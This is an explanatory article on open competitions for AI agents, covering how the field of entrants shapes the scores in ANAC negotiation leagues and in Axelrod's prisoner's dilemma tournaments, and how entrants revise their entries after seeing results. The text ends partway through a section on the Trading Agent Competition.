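# Open competitions for evaluating AI agents, and how the choice of entrants affects the results

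## What is an open competition for AI agents, and what does its score measure?

An open competition for AI agents is an evaluation in which outside people or teams (entrants) submit programs (entries), and the organisers score each entry by having it play or bargain with the others. Researchers hold such competitions in chess, poker, robot football, trading and negotiation. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) describes a famous early competition in 1979, for which the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited scientists from several disciplines to submit programs that played the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game about cooperation. Some recent competitions also accept entries from language models.

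An agent's score in such an event depends on both the agent and the field, which is the set of entries together with the share of matches each accounts for. A negotiating agent that refuses to concede does well against agents that concede easily and badly against agents that also refuse. Replacing half the field may therefore change the order of finish, even if the winner's code stays the same.

### How a competition runs

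The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) has run every year since 2010. Its 2026 edition ended on 20 August at IJCAI-ECAI, an AI conference in Bremen (ANAC, 2026). It had three leagues. In the Automated Negotiation League, two agents bargain over a deal with several issues. In the Supply Chain Management League, each agent runs a simulated factory and negotiates to buy inputs and sell outputs. In the Human-Agent Negotiation league, agents bargain with a person through offers and free text.

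A competition starts with a call for entries, which sets out the task, the rules and the scoring. In the two-agent league, whose call is ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026), the task was to build an agent that misleads its counterpart about what it wants and still gets a good deal. (A counterpart is whoever an agent interacts with, whether opponent, partner or negotiating party.) One agent makes an offer, and the other accepts, makes a counteroffer or walks away. They can keep exchanging offers for a known number of rounds. Each agent knows how much every possible deal is worth to itself and what it gets if there is no deal, but it doesn't know either of these things about the other side.

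The organisers then add the agent's advantage to its share of one extra point. The advantage is the value of the deal minus the value of no deal, divided by the most the agent could have gained. To split the extra point, the organisers have each agent estimate the other's preferences during the talks, rate the accuracy of each estimate from 0 to 1, and divide the point in proportion to the ratings. If A's estimate of B rates 0.8 and B's estimate of A rates 0.4, A takes two thirds of the point, so A gains both by estimating B's preferences accurately and by concealing its own. An agent that produces no estimate rates 0, and its opponent collects the whole point with any estimate that rates above 0. Even in a single negotiation, an agent's score therefore depends partly on how well someone else programmed its opponent.

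A practice period runs from the call to the submission deadline. Entrants in the two-agent league could upload unlimited versions and see their rank on an online leaderboard. The supply-chain league planned an unofficial live competition from 25 March, with an anonymous leaderboard, according to ANAC's *Call for Submissions* (2026). The organisers extended the 2026 deadline to 15 June and offered more than 5,000 euros in travel scholarships, according to Baarslag's *The 17th International Automated Negotiating Agent Competition @IJCAI 2026* (2026).

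ANAC (2026) lists 173 new teams and 190 people for the 2026 season. They submitted 102 agents, of which 78 qualified: 32 in the two-agent league, 19 in the human-agent league, and 13 and 14 in the two tracks of the supply-chain league.

The most common format for matches run on a computer is the round robin, in which every entry plays every other entry and sometimes a copy of itself. ANAC's *Tournament 19190 Results* lists 40 agents (39 from entrants and a default agent) and 25,600 negotiations for the last leaderboard tournament of the two-agent league. That is exactly 16 negotiations for each of the 40 × 40 pairings, which implies that every agent also played a copy of itself. Some events add stages, such as the supply-chain league, which had a qualifying round and then a final among the top scorers.

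Other competitions add a revision round, which lets entrants change their entries after seeing earlier results. Axelrod held one and gave its entrants a detailed analysis of his first tournament. A practice leaderboard has some of the same effect within one season.

Rapoport and colleagues list three decisions that every tournament designer has to make: the format, the criterion of success and the population of contestants. The organisers of an open competition make the first two and leave most of the third to whoever enters. Incomplete paperwork can also affect which agents compete. ChangAgent led the closing leaderboard of the two-agent league with 5,154 points, followed by AgentNexus_2.0 with 5,092 and Snake with 5,020. But Snake is not on ANAC's list of the 32 agents running in the official competition. It is one of five entries with missing metadata, such as a class name, and two others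 had supplied neither a report nor a description. In the standard track of the supply-chain league, the leaderboard's top three agents are all missing from the list. The agents that remained on these lists faced a different set of opponents from the one they had practised against, which alone could change their averages.

### What a fixed test does differently

Most evaluations of AI systems are fixed tests that score each system on a set of tasks, so one system's score doesn't change if another withdraws. In a round robin, where every entry plays every other, a withdrawal leaves each remaining entry with one fewer match, which may raise or lower its average score.

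Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, calls the two approaches "problem benchmarks" and "peer confrontation", and shows that the arithmetic is the same for both. A system's average performance on a benchmark is the sum of its expected results on each problem, each multiplied by that problem's weight. In a competition, opponents take the place of problems. An examiner chooses a benchmark's tasks and their weights in advance, whereas in an open competition each entry is a task for all the others. Hernández-Orallo regards this as the main problem with peer confrontation, and asks how anyone could compare two competitions with different opponents or measure progress from one year to the next.

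Fixed tests also have a selection problem, because somebody picks the tasks. If the set is small and public, developers can tune their systems to it. In the extreme case, a system merely recognises the problem and returns a stored solution. But every system gets the same tasks, and they stay the same from year to year unless the examiner changes them.

*CATArena* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that write code and improve it over several rounds, contains both kinds of task. On what it calls objective tasks, the same official evaluator tests each agent alone. On the competitive tasks, the agents' programs play each other, and the results fill a matrix with a row and a column for every agent. The benchmark's designers ran enough matches to keep fluctuations in this matrix below 5 per cent; for poker they played 100 rounds of 200 to 720 hands each. They conclude that the results "reliably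 reflect the true capabilities of the evaluated models", but repetition alone cannot establish this, because playing more hands reduces the effect of luck without changing which opponents each agent faces.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the score formula

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard game for showing how the field of entrants affects a score. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. With Axelrod's payoffs, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player always scores more by defecting (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects), but both players score less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

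In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players repeat the game, so each can respond to the other's earlier moves. One simple strategy always cooperates, and another always defects. A third, tit for tat, cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move; it won both of Axelrod's tournaments. The table below gives the points that the strategy in each row scores against the strategy in each column in a ten-round match.

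| | Always-cooperate | Always-defect | Tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Always-defect | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| Tit for tat | 30 | 9 | 30 |

Every cell is ten times a single payoff, except the two where always-defect meets tit for tat. Always-defect gets 5 points in the first round, when tit for tat cooperates, and 1 point in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. Tit for tat gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the others, for a total of 9.

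Write $u_{ij}$ for the payoff of entry $i$ against entry $j$, and $p_j$ for entry $j$'s share of the field. The score of entry $i$ is then

$$S_i = \sum_j p_j\, u_{ij}.$$

A ranking compares sums that combine the payoffs $u_{ij}$, which depend on the pair of programs, with the shares $p_j$, which depend on who entered. The ranking therefore doesn't separate the effects of the two.

Suppose that 20 per cent of the field always cooperates, 20 per cent always defects and 60 per cent plays tit for tat, and that entries also play copies of themselves. Tit for tat scores 0.2 × 30 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.6 × 30 = 25.8. Now suppose that 60 per cent always cooperates, 20 per cent always defects and 20 per cent plays tit for tat.

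| | Score with shares 20/20/60 | Score with shares 60/20/20 |
|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 24 | 24 |
| Always-defect | 20.4 | 34.8 |
| Tit for tat | 25.8 | 25.8 |

Tit for tat wins in the first field, and always-defect wins in the second by a wide margin. Tit for tat scores 25.8 in both, because it earns 30 points against either an unconditional cooperator or its own copy, and the share of defectors is the same. It loses in the second field because always-defect meets more unconditional cooperators there, and 30 of always-defect's 34.8 points come from them. If the share of defectors stays at 20 per cent, always-defect overtakes tit for tat when unconditional cooperators make up more than 35 per cent of the field.

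Smaller decisions by the organisers can also change the ranking. The 20/20/60 field could consist of five entries, one that always cooperates, one that always defects and three that play tit for tat. If the organisers drop the matches in which an entry plays itself, the scores become 22.5 for always-cooperate, 23 for always-defect and 24.75 for tit for tat. Tit for tat still wins, but the other two swap places. If the organisers counted matches won instead of points, always-defect would come first in either field, because it outscores each of the other strategies when they meet.

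The formula assumes that each match involves only two entries and is independent of other matches. The rules of the two-agent negotiation league help ensure this by forbidding agents to store anything between negotiations. The supply-chain league fits the formula less well, because several factories trade in one simulated market and an agent's profit from one partner can depend on who else is there to sell to. An agent's score still depends on the field in such a market, but the dependence is harder to write down, because a proper payoff table would need a cell for every combination of agents, and Hernández-Orallo points out that the number of combinations can explode.

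In a real competition, the shares $p_j$ can be partly accidental. *Not Yet* (2026) reports on a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide a limited force among several battlefields. The organisers wanted 207 strategies from language models, about eight from each, to match the number of valid human strategies. Some models broke the rules, so the organisers filled the gaps with strategies from randomly drawn models. As a result, some models had more entries than others for reasons unrelated to how well they play, and *Not Yet* warns readers to keep this in mind when they look at the leaderboard.

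In a practice tournament on 20 March 2026, the league's default agent came first of four with 5,155 points, according to ANAC's *Tournament 18922 Results* (2026). The other three were stock agents called Boulware, Linear and Conceder, named for how quickly they concede. In the closing tournament the default agent, with the same identification number, came last of 40 with 1,245 points. Its March score would have won that tournament by one point. The fall suggests that an agent's score depends on its opponents, but the organisers also changed the negotiation scenarios between the two tournaments, so we can't tell from the two tables how much of the fall is due to the new opponents.

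### Three questions behind one ranking

People read rankings for different reasons, and the same list of scores may serve one of them and mislead another.

The entrant at the top of the ranking won the event, because the rules defined winning as having the highest score in that field. The only remaining check is whether luck decided a close finish. By this definition, always-defect wins the second field of the example.

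A plain average counts points taken from a very weak entry the same as points taken from an excellent one, so an agent that specialises in exploiting weak entries can finish first even if it does poorly against strong ones. The payoff table shows how each agent does against a particular strong opponent. Against tit for tat, always-defect gets 14 points, while the other two agents each get 30. But someone still has to decide which opponents are strong, and the obvious way is to consult a ranking, which itself depends on who entered. Rating systems such as Elo, familiar from chess, account for opponents' strength but must also estimate it from results.

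A company choosing an agent instead wants to know which one will do well in use. That depends on the deployment counterparts, meaning the people and systems the agent will meet there. The company needs the same sum as in the formula, but weighted by each kind of counterpart's share of its own business. It can apply these weights to the competition's payoff table if every kind took part. Otherwise, the table has no columns for the missing kinds, and changing the weights can't supply their payoffs.

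In the human-agent league, agents are supposed to bargain with people, but a high place on the closing leaderboard is evidence about bargaining with other programs. The leaderboard, published in ANAC's *Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026), rests on 576 negotiations, which is the total when 24 agents, including the organisers' default agent, each meet all 24. The organisers evidently did not consider this ranking sufficient, since they gave awards for subjective evaluation as well as for individual advantage.

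It is easy to treat the result of one competition as a general finding about strategy. Rapoport and colleagues note that Axelrod opened the article on his first tournament by calling it a "primer" on how to play the game effectively, which turns the result of one event into general advice. ANAC (2026) describes its competition as "a unique benchmark for evaluating practical negotiation strategies". Neither description is unreasonable, but each depends on the entrants resembling the opponents the reader has in mind, and a table of scores does not show whether they do.

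### Why organisers leave the door open

The organisers could avoid much of this by writing all the opponents themselves. They invite outsiders mainly because outsiders think of strategies the organisers would not. For 2026, ANAC expects "innovative and novel agent strategies" and says the submitted agents will serve as a repository for other researchers. Entrants in the two-agent league must therefore submit their source code, which goes into a public package after the event. The code and reports of the previous year's agents are already online (ANAC, *ANL 2025*, 2025).

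New opponents are especially useful when the task is new, and ANAC changes its task often. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 competition focused on negotiations that involve several deals and on agents that conduct many negotiations at once in a supply chain. In 2026 the two-agent league turned to deception. The organiser of a new contest in deception has few existing deceptive agents to test it with, and 39 submissions quickly supply them. Entrants, unlike organisers, are also trying to win, so they look for weaknesses in the other agents and in the scoring rule. The league expects this and threatens to disqualify anyone who exploits bugs in the code.

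There is also a technical argument for open competitions. Hernández-Orallo observes that if developers know the opponents in advance, they can build systems that beat those opponents and few others. Entrants in an open competition cannot be sure which opponents they will face, although a practice leaderboard gives them a fair idea.

Axelrod's motive in 1979 was much the same as that of ANAC's organizers. He thought that earlier research had failed to show how to play the iterated prisoner's dilemma well, so he asked 14 scientists who had studied the game to send him their programs. According to Rapoport and colleagues, he believed from the start that a strategy's success was likely to depend on the strategies it met as well as on its own character.

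## Did tit for tat win Axelrod's tournaments because of who entered?

Tit for tat's wins depended to a large extent on who entered. It would have lost the first of Axelrod's two tournaments, whose results he published in 1980, if either of two particular programs had been missing. Its win in the second involved some luck but is harder to overturn, because tit for tat usually stays first when researchers add a few strategies to the original entries. It finishes well down the table, however, when the field is much more varied.

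### Two kingmakers in the first tournament

The 14 programs came from economists, psychologists, sociologists, political scientists and mathematicians, according to Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He added a program called Random, which cooperates or defects with equal probability. Each program played 200 moves against every other program and against a copy of itself, and Axelrod ranked them by total points. Two programs that cooperate throughout a match get 600 points each, and two that defect throughout get 200 each. Tit for tat, the simplest program submitted, won with an average of 504 points per match, and a program by Tideman and Chieruzzi came second with 500.

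The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's word for a program that is never the first to defect. They scored between 594 and 602 in matches among themselves, so these matches barely separated them. Their order was largely settled by two programs from the lower half, by Graaskamp and Downing, which Axelrod called kingmakers. Rapoport and colleagues reprint the score of every match, so the averages can be recalculated without one or both kingmakers. The last three columns of this table show the recalculated averages for the eight nice programs.

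| Program | Average score | Against Graaskamp | Against Downing | Average without Graaskamp | Average without Downing | Average without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 504 | 597 | 597 | 498 | 498 | 490 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 500 | 310 | 601 | 514 | 493 | 507 |
| Nydegger | 486 | 433 | 158 | 490 | 509 | 515 |
| Grofman | 482 | 376 | 309 | 490 | 495 | 504 |
| Shubik | 481 | 348 | 271 | 490 | 496 | 507 |
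| Stein and Rapoport | 478 | 319 | 200 | 489 | 498 | 511 |
| Friedman | 473 | 307 | 207 | 485 | 493 | 507 |
| Davis | 472 | 307 | 194 | 484 | 492 | 506 |

Tideman and Chieruzzi would have won if Graaskamp had not entered, and Nydegger would have won if Downing had not entered. If neither Graaskamp nor Downing had entered, tit for tat would have come eighth, behind every other nice program.

Tit for tat deserves credit for scoring 597 points against each kingmaker, since no other program cooperated almost fully with both. But a different group of 14 experts might not have submitted two kingmakers, and against the other five low-placed programs, tit for tat did worse than all seven of its rivals.

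Nobody can rerun the first tournament exactly, because the code is lost. The blog post *Not reproducing Axelrod's first tournament* (Un peu de math, 2019) describes an attempt to rebuild the programs from Axelrod's published descriptions and play the tournament 500 times. Grofman's program came first and tit for tat eighth, although the top eight had similar scores. The post offers several possible reasons. Axelrod may have played too few repetitions to average out chance, or the rebuilt programs may differ from the originals because some of the descriptions, such as that of Graaskamp's program, are imprecise. A mistake in rebuilding Graaskamp's program alone could easily keep tit for tat out of first place, as the table shows.

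Rapoport and colleagues tested whether the format had helped tit for tat. They used the original match scores to calculate what would have happened if the 15 programs had been split into three groups of five, with a round robin in each group and a final between the three winners. They did this for all 756,756 ways of forming the groups. Tit for tat won its group more often than any other program, in 42.1 per cent of cases, but it won only 11.0 per cent of the finals. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30.0 per cent and Stein and Rapoport's won 24.8 per cent. When only the eight nice programs played one another, Stein and Rapoport's came first and tit for tat tied with three others for last place.

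However, the margins between the nice programs were very small. Tit for tat scored 595 against Stein and Rapoport's program, which scored 600. Those scores result if both sides cooperate for 198 moves and Stein and Rapoport's program defects on the last two. Each side has 594 points after 198 moves; the defector then adds 5 and 1, and tit for tat adds 0 and 1. Tit for tat's match against Tideman and Chieruzzi's program had the same scores. The result of the regrouping therefore depends heavily on a few points gained at the end of matches whose length every entrant knew in advance. It shows that a change of format can produce a different winner, but it is weak evidence that the two programs that overtook tit for tat are better in any way other than the timing of their last defections.

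Changing the scoring would have made a larger difference, even with the same 14 entrants. Tit for tat can never outscore its opponent in a match, because it defects only after the opponent has done so. It therefore comes last of the 15 when they are ranked by matches won. Rapoport and colleagues found a correlation of −0.10 between the ranking by points and the ranking by wins, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs, the correlation was −0.45. They also cite simulations by Kretz in which different payoff values produced different winners.

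### The second tournament and Axelrod's own check

For the second tournament, Axelrod received 62 programs from six countries, most of them from computer hobbyists. Professors of evolutionary biology, physics and computer science also entered, as did people from the five disciplines represented in the first tournament. With Random, the field had 63 programs. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, who had submitted tit for tat the first time, submitted it again. (He is not the Amnon Rapoport of the 2015 reanalysis.)

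This time the entrants didn't know how long a match would last. The rules gave each move a 0.346 per cent chance of being the last, for an expected median of 200 moves. Axelrod drew five lengths in advance and used the same five for every pair. His article lists only four of them (63, 77, 151 and 308) but gives the average of all five as 151. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, work out from this that the fifth was 156.

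Tit for tat won again. Axelrod credited its success to five properties. It is nice, and it is provocable, meaning it retaliates when the other player defects. It is forgiving, meaning it cooperates again as soon as the other player does. It is not envious, so it does not try to outscore its opponent. It is also simple enough for an opponent to work out.

Axelrod also checked whether the result depended on the particular mix of entries. He looked for a small set of programs whose matches would predict how well any entry did overall, and settled on five, called S6, Reversed State Transition, Ruler, Tester and Tranquilizer. Write $u_{i1}$ to $u_{i5}$ for the average points per move that entry $i$ scored against these five, in that order. His regression predicts the entry's overall score as

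$$\hat S_i = 0.795 + 0.202\,u_{i1} + 0.198\,u_{i2} + 0.110\,u_{i3} + 0.072\,u_{i4} + 0.086\,u_{i5}.$$

An entry that got 3 points per move, the payoff for mutual cooperation, against all five would have a predicted score of 2.80. The formula accounted for 97.9 per cent of the variance in the scores. Knight and colleagues found that the same five programs accounted for 95.7 per cent in their replay of the tournament, and that using more than five predictors brought little improvement.

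Axelrod could use these representatives to calculate how the tournament would have turned out with a different mix of entrants. According to *Cooperation*, an account of the tournaments on a personal website, he computed six hypothetical replays in which one representative or another was dominant, and tit for tat came first in five and second in the sixth. (The account gives six representatives, one more than Knight and colleagues list.) In *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1980) concludes that such hypothetical tournaments demonstrate "the robustness of the results".

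They do show that tit for tat's win did not depend on the exact proportions of the original field. But Axelrod varied only the shares $p_j$ in the score formula and kept the original payoffs $u_{ij}$, so he could not test tit for tat against kinds of opponents that nobody had submitted.

Axelrod later found that strategies nobody had submitted could do better than tit for tat against much the same opponents. In *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1987), he used eight entries from the second tournament to represent the field. He then used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and mutates the more successful candidates, to search for strategies that scored well against those eight. Each candidate's move depended on the outcomes of the previous three moves. He did 40 runs, with 20 candidates in each of 50 generations.

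Most runs produced rules that behaved much like tit for tat. But in 11 runs, the median rule scored substantially higher than tit for tat. These rules defected on the first move and used the opponent's response to tell which of the eight they were facing. They then exploited one of the eight and went back to cooperating with most of the others. No entrant had submitted a program that could do this.

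Tit for tat was the best program submitted, but not the best possible reply to the field. Axelrod would not call the evolved rules better, because they were "probably not very robust in other environments". His caution is sensible, but the same doubt applies to tit for tat. By then it had won in two fields, and the entrants in the second knew that it had won the first.

### Replaying the second tournament

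The second tournament is easier to check than the first because the Fortran code of its entries survives on a University of Michigan website. Knight and colleagues made the few changes needed to compile it with modern software and connected it to Axelrod-Python, an open-source library for prisoner's dilemma tournaments, so the original programs chose every move. They did not have the final code Axelrod used to run the event or the random numbers he drew. Some programs make random choices, so Knight and colleagues played the whole tournament 25,000 times with the five match lengths.

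Tit for tat came first on average, with 2.878 points per move, and Otto Borufsen's program came second with 2.861. Roger Hotz's program was last, as in 1980. Of the 63 programs, 40 changed rank, most of them by one to three places. Near the top, Danny Champion's program moved the most, falling from 2nd to 12th. Its code did not reset a count of the opponent's cooperative moves at the start of each match. Knight and colleagues corrected this bug, but they don't know whether it affected the original result.

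Tit for tat won 63.2 per cent of the 25,000 runs, Borufsen's program won 31.4 per cent, and seven other programs shared the rest. Axelrod ran the event only once, so with the same entrants and rules there was more than a one-in-three chance that a different program would have won. This is due to luck rather than to who entered, but it also weakens any general lesson drawn from tit for tat's win.

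If Borufsen's program had won, people might have drawn a slightly different lesson. They could still have praised reciprocity, but it would have been harder to praise simplicity. The program normally plays much like tit for tat, but it also tries to break out of mutual defection and out of sequences in which the two sides take turns defecting. Every 25 moves it checks how often the opponent has cooperated, and it switches to defection if the opponent seems to be random or mostly uncooperative.

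In the replay, programs cooperated on 75 per cent of moves on average, and only those in the bottom 14 per cent of the ranking cooperated less than half the time. The leading programs cooperated almost perfectly with one another. Knight and colleagues think this is partly because many entrants, knowing the first result, wrote programs that resembled tit for tat or cooperated well with it.

Such a field suits tit for tat. The strategy matches its opponent's level of cooperation, so it gets close to 3 points per move from a cooperative opponent and loses little to a hostile one. It doesn't exploit programs that would tolerate defection, but this lowers its score only slightly if the field has few of them.

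### Adding one to four strategies

Knight and colleagues tested what would have happened if a few more people had entered. They took 209 strategies from the library that were not in the original tournament and played every strategy against every other, with 250 repetitions of each match length. From these results, they calculated the outcome of adding every possible group of one to four new strategies to the original 63, for a total of 78,760,605 simulated tournaments.

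| Strategies added | Tournaments | Tit for tat wins | Borufsen's program wins | Another original entry wins | An added strategy wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | 84.7% | 14.8% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 2 | 21,736 | 71.7% | 26.9% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1,499,784 | 60.8% | 36.6% | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 77,238,876 | 75.4% | 21.7% | 1.1% | 1.8% |

Tit for tat wins most of these tournaments. The added strategies almost never win, and their main effect is on whether tit for tat or Borufsen's program wins. Similarly, Graaskamp's and Downing's programs affected who won the first tournament, though neither was a contender.

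Tit for tat's share of wins falls as the number of added strategies goes from one to three, then rises again with four. Knight and colleagues don't explain this pattern, so the table does not support any simple rule about how tit for tat's chances change as the field grows. They also say that one extra entry substantially increases its probability of winning. If they are comparing 84.7 per cent with the 63 per cent from the replay, the two figures measure different things. The 63 per cent is the share of repeated runs of a single field that tit for tat won, and only luck varied between those runs. The 84.7 per cent is the share of different fields it won, 177 out of 209. Each field's winner was calculated from many repetitions, which removes most of the luck.

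Adding four programs is also a mild test, because the original programs still make up 94 per cent of the field and every program's average comes mainly from the same matches as before. Another simulation in the same study shows that a small collection of well-chosen strategies can be enough to beat tit for tat. When Knight and colleagues added the strategies from a tournament by Stewart and Plotkin, the original entries still made up most of the field and the average level of cooperation was still about 73 per cent, but tit for tat came fourth with 2.812 points per move. The winner, with 2.834, was a "generous" strategy, which sometimes cooperates after the opponent has defected. Borufsen's program was second, and a generous version of tit for tat was third.

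### A field of 272 strategies, and the effect of noise

The largest tournament in the study contains all 63 programs from 1980 and the 209 library strategies, so the original entries make up less than a quarter of the field. Tit for tat comes 57th, behind 18 of the original programs. The best of these is Borufsen's, in 16th place. Some programs that attracted little attention in 1980 rise in the rankings, including one that came 33rd then and is now 20th overall and third among the original entries. The program that came eighth in 1980 falls to 110th.

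The average cooperation rate in this field is 63 per cent, compared with 75 per cent in the original. Machine-learning methods that automatically adjusted a program to improve its score produced 11 of the top 15 strategies. The leaders cooperate with one another, as in 1980, but appear to gain an advantage by exploiting weaker strategies. Tit for tat cannot gain points this way because it never defects against a program that always cooperates.

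Even without new entrants, a small change in the rules is enough to displace tit for tat from first place. In a noisy tournament, each move has a small probability of coming out as the opposite of what the program chose. Suppose that two copies of tit for tat are cooperating, and one of them defects by accident. The other defects in reply on the next move, while the first goes back to cooperating. They then alternate, so each gets 5 points and 0 points in turn, for an average of 2.5 per move instead of 3, until another accident occurs. That accident may restore cooperation or leave them both defecting for 1 point per move.

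When Knight and colleagues gave the original field a 1 per cent chance of error on each move, tit for tat came 28th of 63. The winning program had finished 47th in 1980. Average cooperation fell to 65 per cent, with the winner cooperating on 61 per cent of moves and tit for tat on 70 per cent. Knight and colleagues warn that the comparison is not entirely fair, because many entrants would probably have written more forgiving programs if the rules had mentioned errors. The new ranking is therefore weak evidence of the entrants' skill, but it shows that the 1980 ranking depended on the rules as well as on the field.

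Some of the more elaborate entries from 1980 do well when the field is larger and noise is added. In the tournament with 272 strategies, the best original program comes fifth with 1 per cent noise and third with 5 per cent, while tit for tat comes 70th and 69th. Knight and colleagues suggest that the elaborate programs had mechanisms for handling errors and difficult opponents, and that these were of little use among the cooperative entries of 1980.

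### How much the result generalises

Knight and colleagues call tit for tat "remarkably robust" when most opponents come from the original pool, and say that the replay supports Axelrod's conclusion about the value of reciprocity. Knight (2025), in a blog post also titled *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, draws a harsher conclusion from the simulations with one to four additions. He argues that tit for tat kept winning because the original field suited it so well, and that "generalising from that tournament is a mistake".

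These conclusions are compatible because they concern different claims. We can be fairly confident that Axelrod's second result, unlike his first, was not a fluke of one or two entries. The simulations with a few additions bear mainly on this claim, since they leave the field almost unchanged. The second result is a much weaker guide to how to play the iterated prisoner's dilemma against a wide range of opponents. The tournament with 272 strategies bears on that question, and there tit for tat does respectably but not especially well.

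In a 2024 study, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper ran 195 strategies from published work through thousands of tournaments under more varied conditions, according to *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2025), a summary of the research by the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology. Strategies that did well in settings like Axelrod's often struggled against more varied opponents. The researchers found no single best strategy, so they looked for properties that successful strategies shared.

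Their list overlaps with Axelrod's on reciprocity, and partly on niceness, which they recommend when there is no noise or when games are long. Axelrod advised players not to be envious and to keep their strategies simple, whereas the new list recommends being "a little envious" and accepts that a strategy may be clever. It also recommends being generous when there is noise, and adjusting to how much the rest of the field cooperates. This last recommendation is hard to reconcile with the idea that one program is best everywhere.

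This study and the tournament with 272 strategies do not independently confirm each other. Both use Axelrod-Python, and Glynatsi, Knight and Harper also co-wrote the 2025 paper.

The library's contents also depend on who chose to contribute. Knight started it in 2015 and describes contributions from a broad community that includes students. Some contributors implemented strategies from the literature, some invented their own, and some used machine learning to train strategies against others in the library. Several entries are variants of one another. The top 16 of the large tournament include two versions each of the strategies Gradual and Evolved FSM 16, and one of the Evolved FSM 16 versions was trained for noise. Each variant counts as a separate opponent, so a type of strategy that contributors found interesting has more influence on the averages than one they ignored.

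No tournament can avoid this by including every possible strategy. Knight puts their number on the order of $2^{10^{120}}$, and even a complete list would not determine how often each should appear. So tit for tat's 57th place doesn't measure its general quality, and neither did its first place in 1980. The 57th place is a counterexample to the claim that tit for tat comes first in any sufficiently varied field. But it doesn't establish that the 56 strategies above it would do better against some other set of opponents, and many of them could have ranked below it if people had contributed different strategies to the library.

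## What happens when entrants revise after seeing the results?

Revising an entry can raise its score in two ways. The entrant may repair a fault that loses points against almost any opponent, such as a counter the program fails to reset between matches. Or the entrant may fit the entry to the opponents it has just met, a gain that can disappear when those opponents change. There is good evidence that entrants fit their entries to the field, but much less that revision makes entries better in general, mainly because few organisers have played revised entries against opponents the entrants had never seen.

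### How to tell the two effects apart

Fitting a program to past results can backfire even in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier field of 60 per cent unconditional cooperators, 20 per cent unconditional defectors and 20 per cent tit for tat, always-defect won with 34.8 points to always-cooperate's 24. Suppose the field is large, and one entrant responds to these results by changing a program from always-cooperate to always-defect, for an expected gain of 10.8 points. The entrants behind the other unconditional cooperators see the same results and all switch to tit for tat. The new field is 20 per cent always-defect and 80 per cent tit for tat, so the revised program scores only 13.2, whereas the old one would have scored 24.

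Write $u(a, F)$ for the average score of version $a$ against field $F$. If an entrant replaces version $a_0$ with $a_1$ while the field changes from $F_0$ to $F_1$, the entrant's score changes by

$$u(a_1,F_1)-u(a_0,F_0)=\big[u(a_1,F_1)-u(a_0,F_1)\big]+\big[u(a_0,F_1)-u(a_0,F_0)\big].$$

An entrant's score can change between rounds because it revised its own agent and because the other entrants revised theirs. Two successive leaderboards show only the total change. To separate the two effects, the organisers have to keep the entrant's old version and play it in the new field as well. The difference between the old and new versions' scores in the new field is the effect of the entrant's own revision. The change in the old version's score from the old field to the new one is the effect of everyone else's revisions.

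That still doesn't show whether the revision helps against other opponents. To find out, organisers can play the original and revised programs against the old field, the new field and a set of opponents that no entrant has seen. A general improvement should raise the score against all three. If the revision helps only against the field the entrant studied, it was probably fitted to that field. The results against unseen opponents are the most informative, because an entrant who knows the old field and guesses how it will change can do well in both fields without writing a generally good program.

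### What entrants learned from Axelrod's first tournament

Before his second tournament, Axelrod told the entrants about three rules that would have won the first. The simplest was tit for two tats, which defects only after its opponent has defected twice in a row. He had sent it to prospective entrants as a sample program for the first tournament, but nobody submitted it. Another was Look Ahead, which borrowed a technique from chess programs. The third was a more optimistic version of Downing's program. The original estimated how its opponent responded to cooperation and defection. It began by assuming the opponent didn't respond at all, so it defected on its first two moves and provoked retaliation.

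The biologist John Maynard Smith submitted tit for two tats to the second tournament, where it came 24th. A revised version of Downing's program finished outside the top 15. Axelrod's claim about the first tournament could still be correct, because the second had different entrants. He had picked the three rules by their scores against the first tournament's entrants, which is a form of fitting even if nobody changes any code.

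In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod attributes the result to the different lessons that entrants drew from his analysis. Some decided to be nice and forgiving, while others expected a forgiving field and tried to exploit it. For example, a program called Tester defects on the first move. If the opponent retaliates, Tester goes back to cooperating and plays tit for tat. If not, it soon starts to defect on every other move. Tit for two tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, so it never retaliates against Tester. Once Tester is defecting on every other move, it alternates between 5 and 3 points, an average of 4 per move, while tit for two tats alternates between 0 and 3, an average of 1.5.

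The exploiters didn't win either. Tester came 46th, and Tranquilizer, which cooperates for a dozen or more moves before occasionally defecting, came 27th. Both gained points from forgiving programs but lost them against programs that retaliated. When Tester plays tit for tat, its opening defection leaves each side one point worse off.

### How trading agents changed during a competition

The Trading Agent Competition (TAC), an annual series that began in 2000, let teams change their agents between rounds but not within a round. In its first game, eight agents bought flights, hotel rooms and entertainment tickets for their clients. Hotel prices depended on how all eight bid, so predicting prices partly meant predicting how the other agents would bid.

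Wellman, Reeves and colleagues (2011), in *Price Prediction in a Trading Agent Competition*, surveyed the 19 teams from the 2002 event. Thirteen reported that their agents explicitly predicted hotel prices, and 12 of those used data from earlier games. One of those 12, SouthamptonTAC, sorted past games into competitive, semi-competitive and non-competitive groups, each with its own reference prices. It switched to the non-competitive prices for the last eight games of the final and came second, with 3,385 points to the winner's 3,413.

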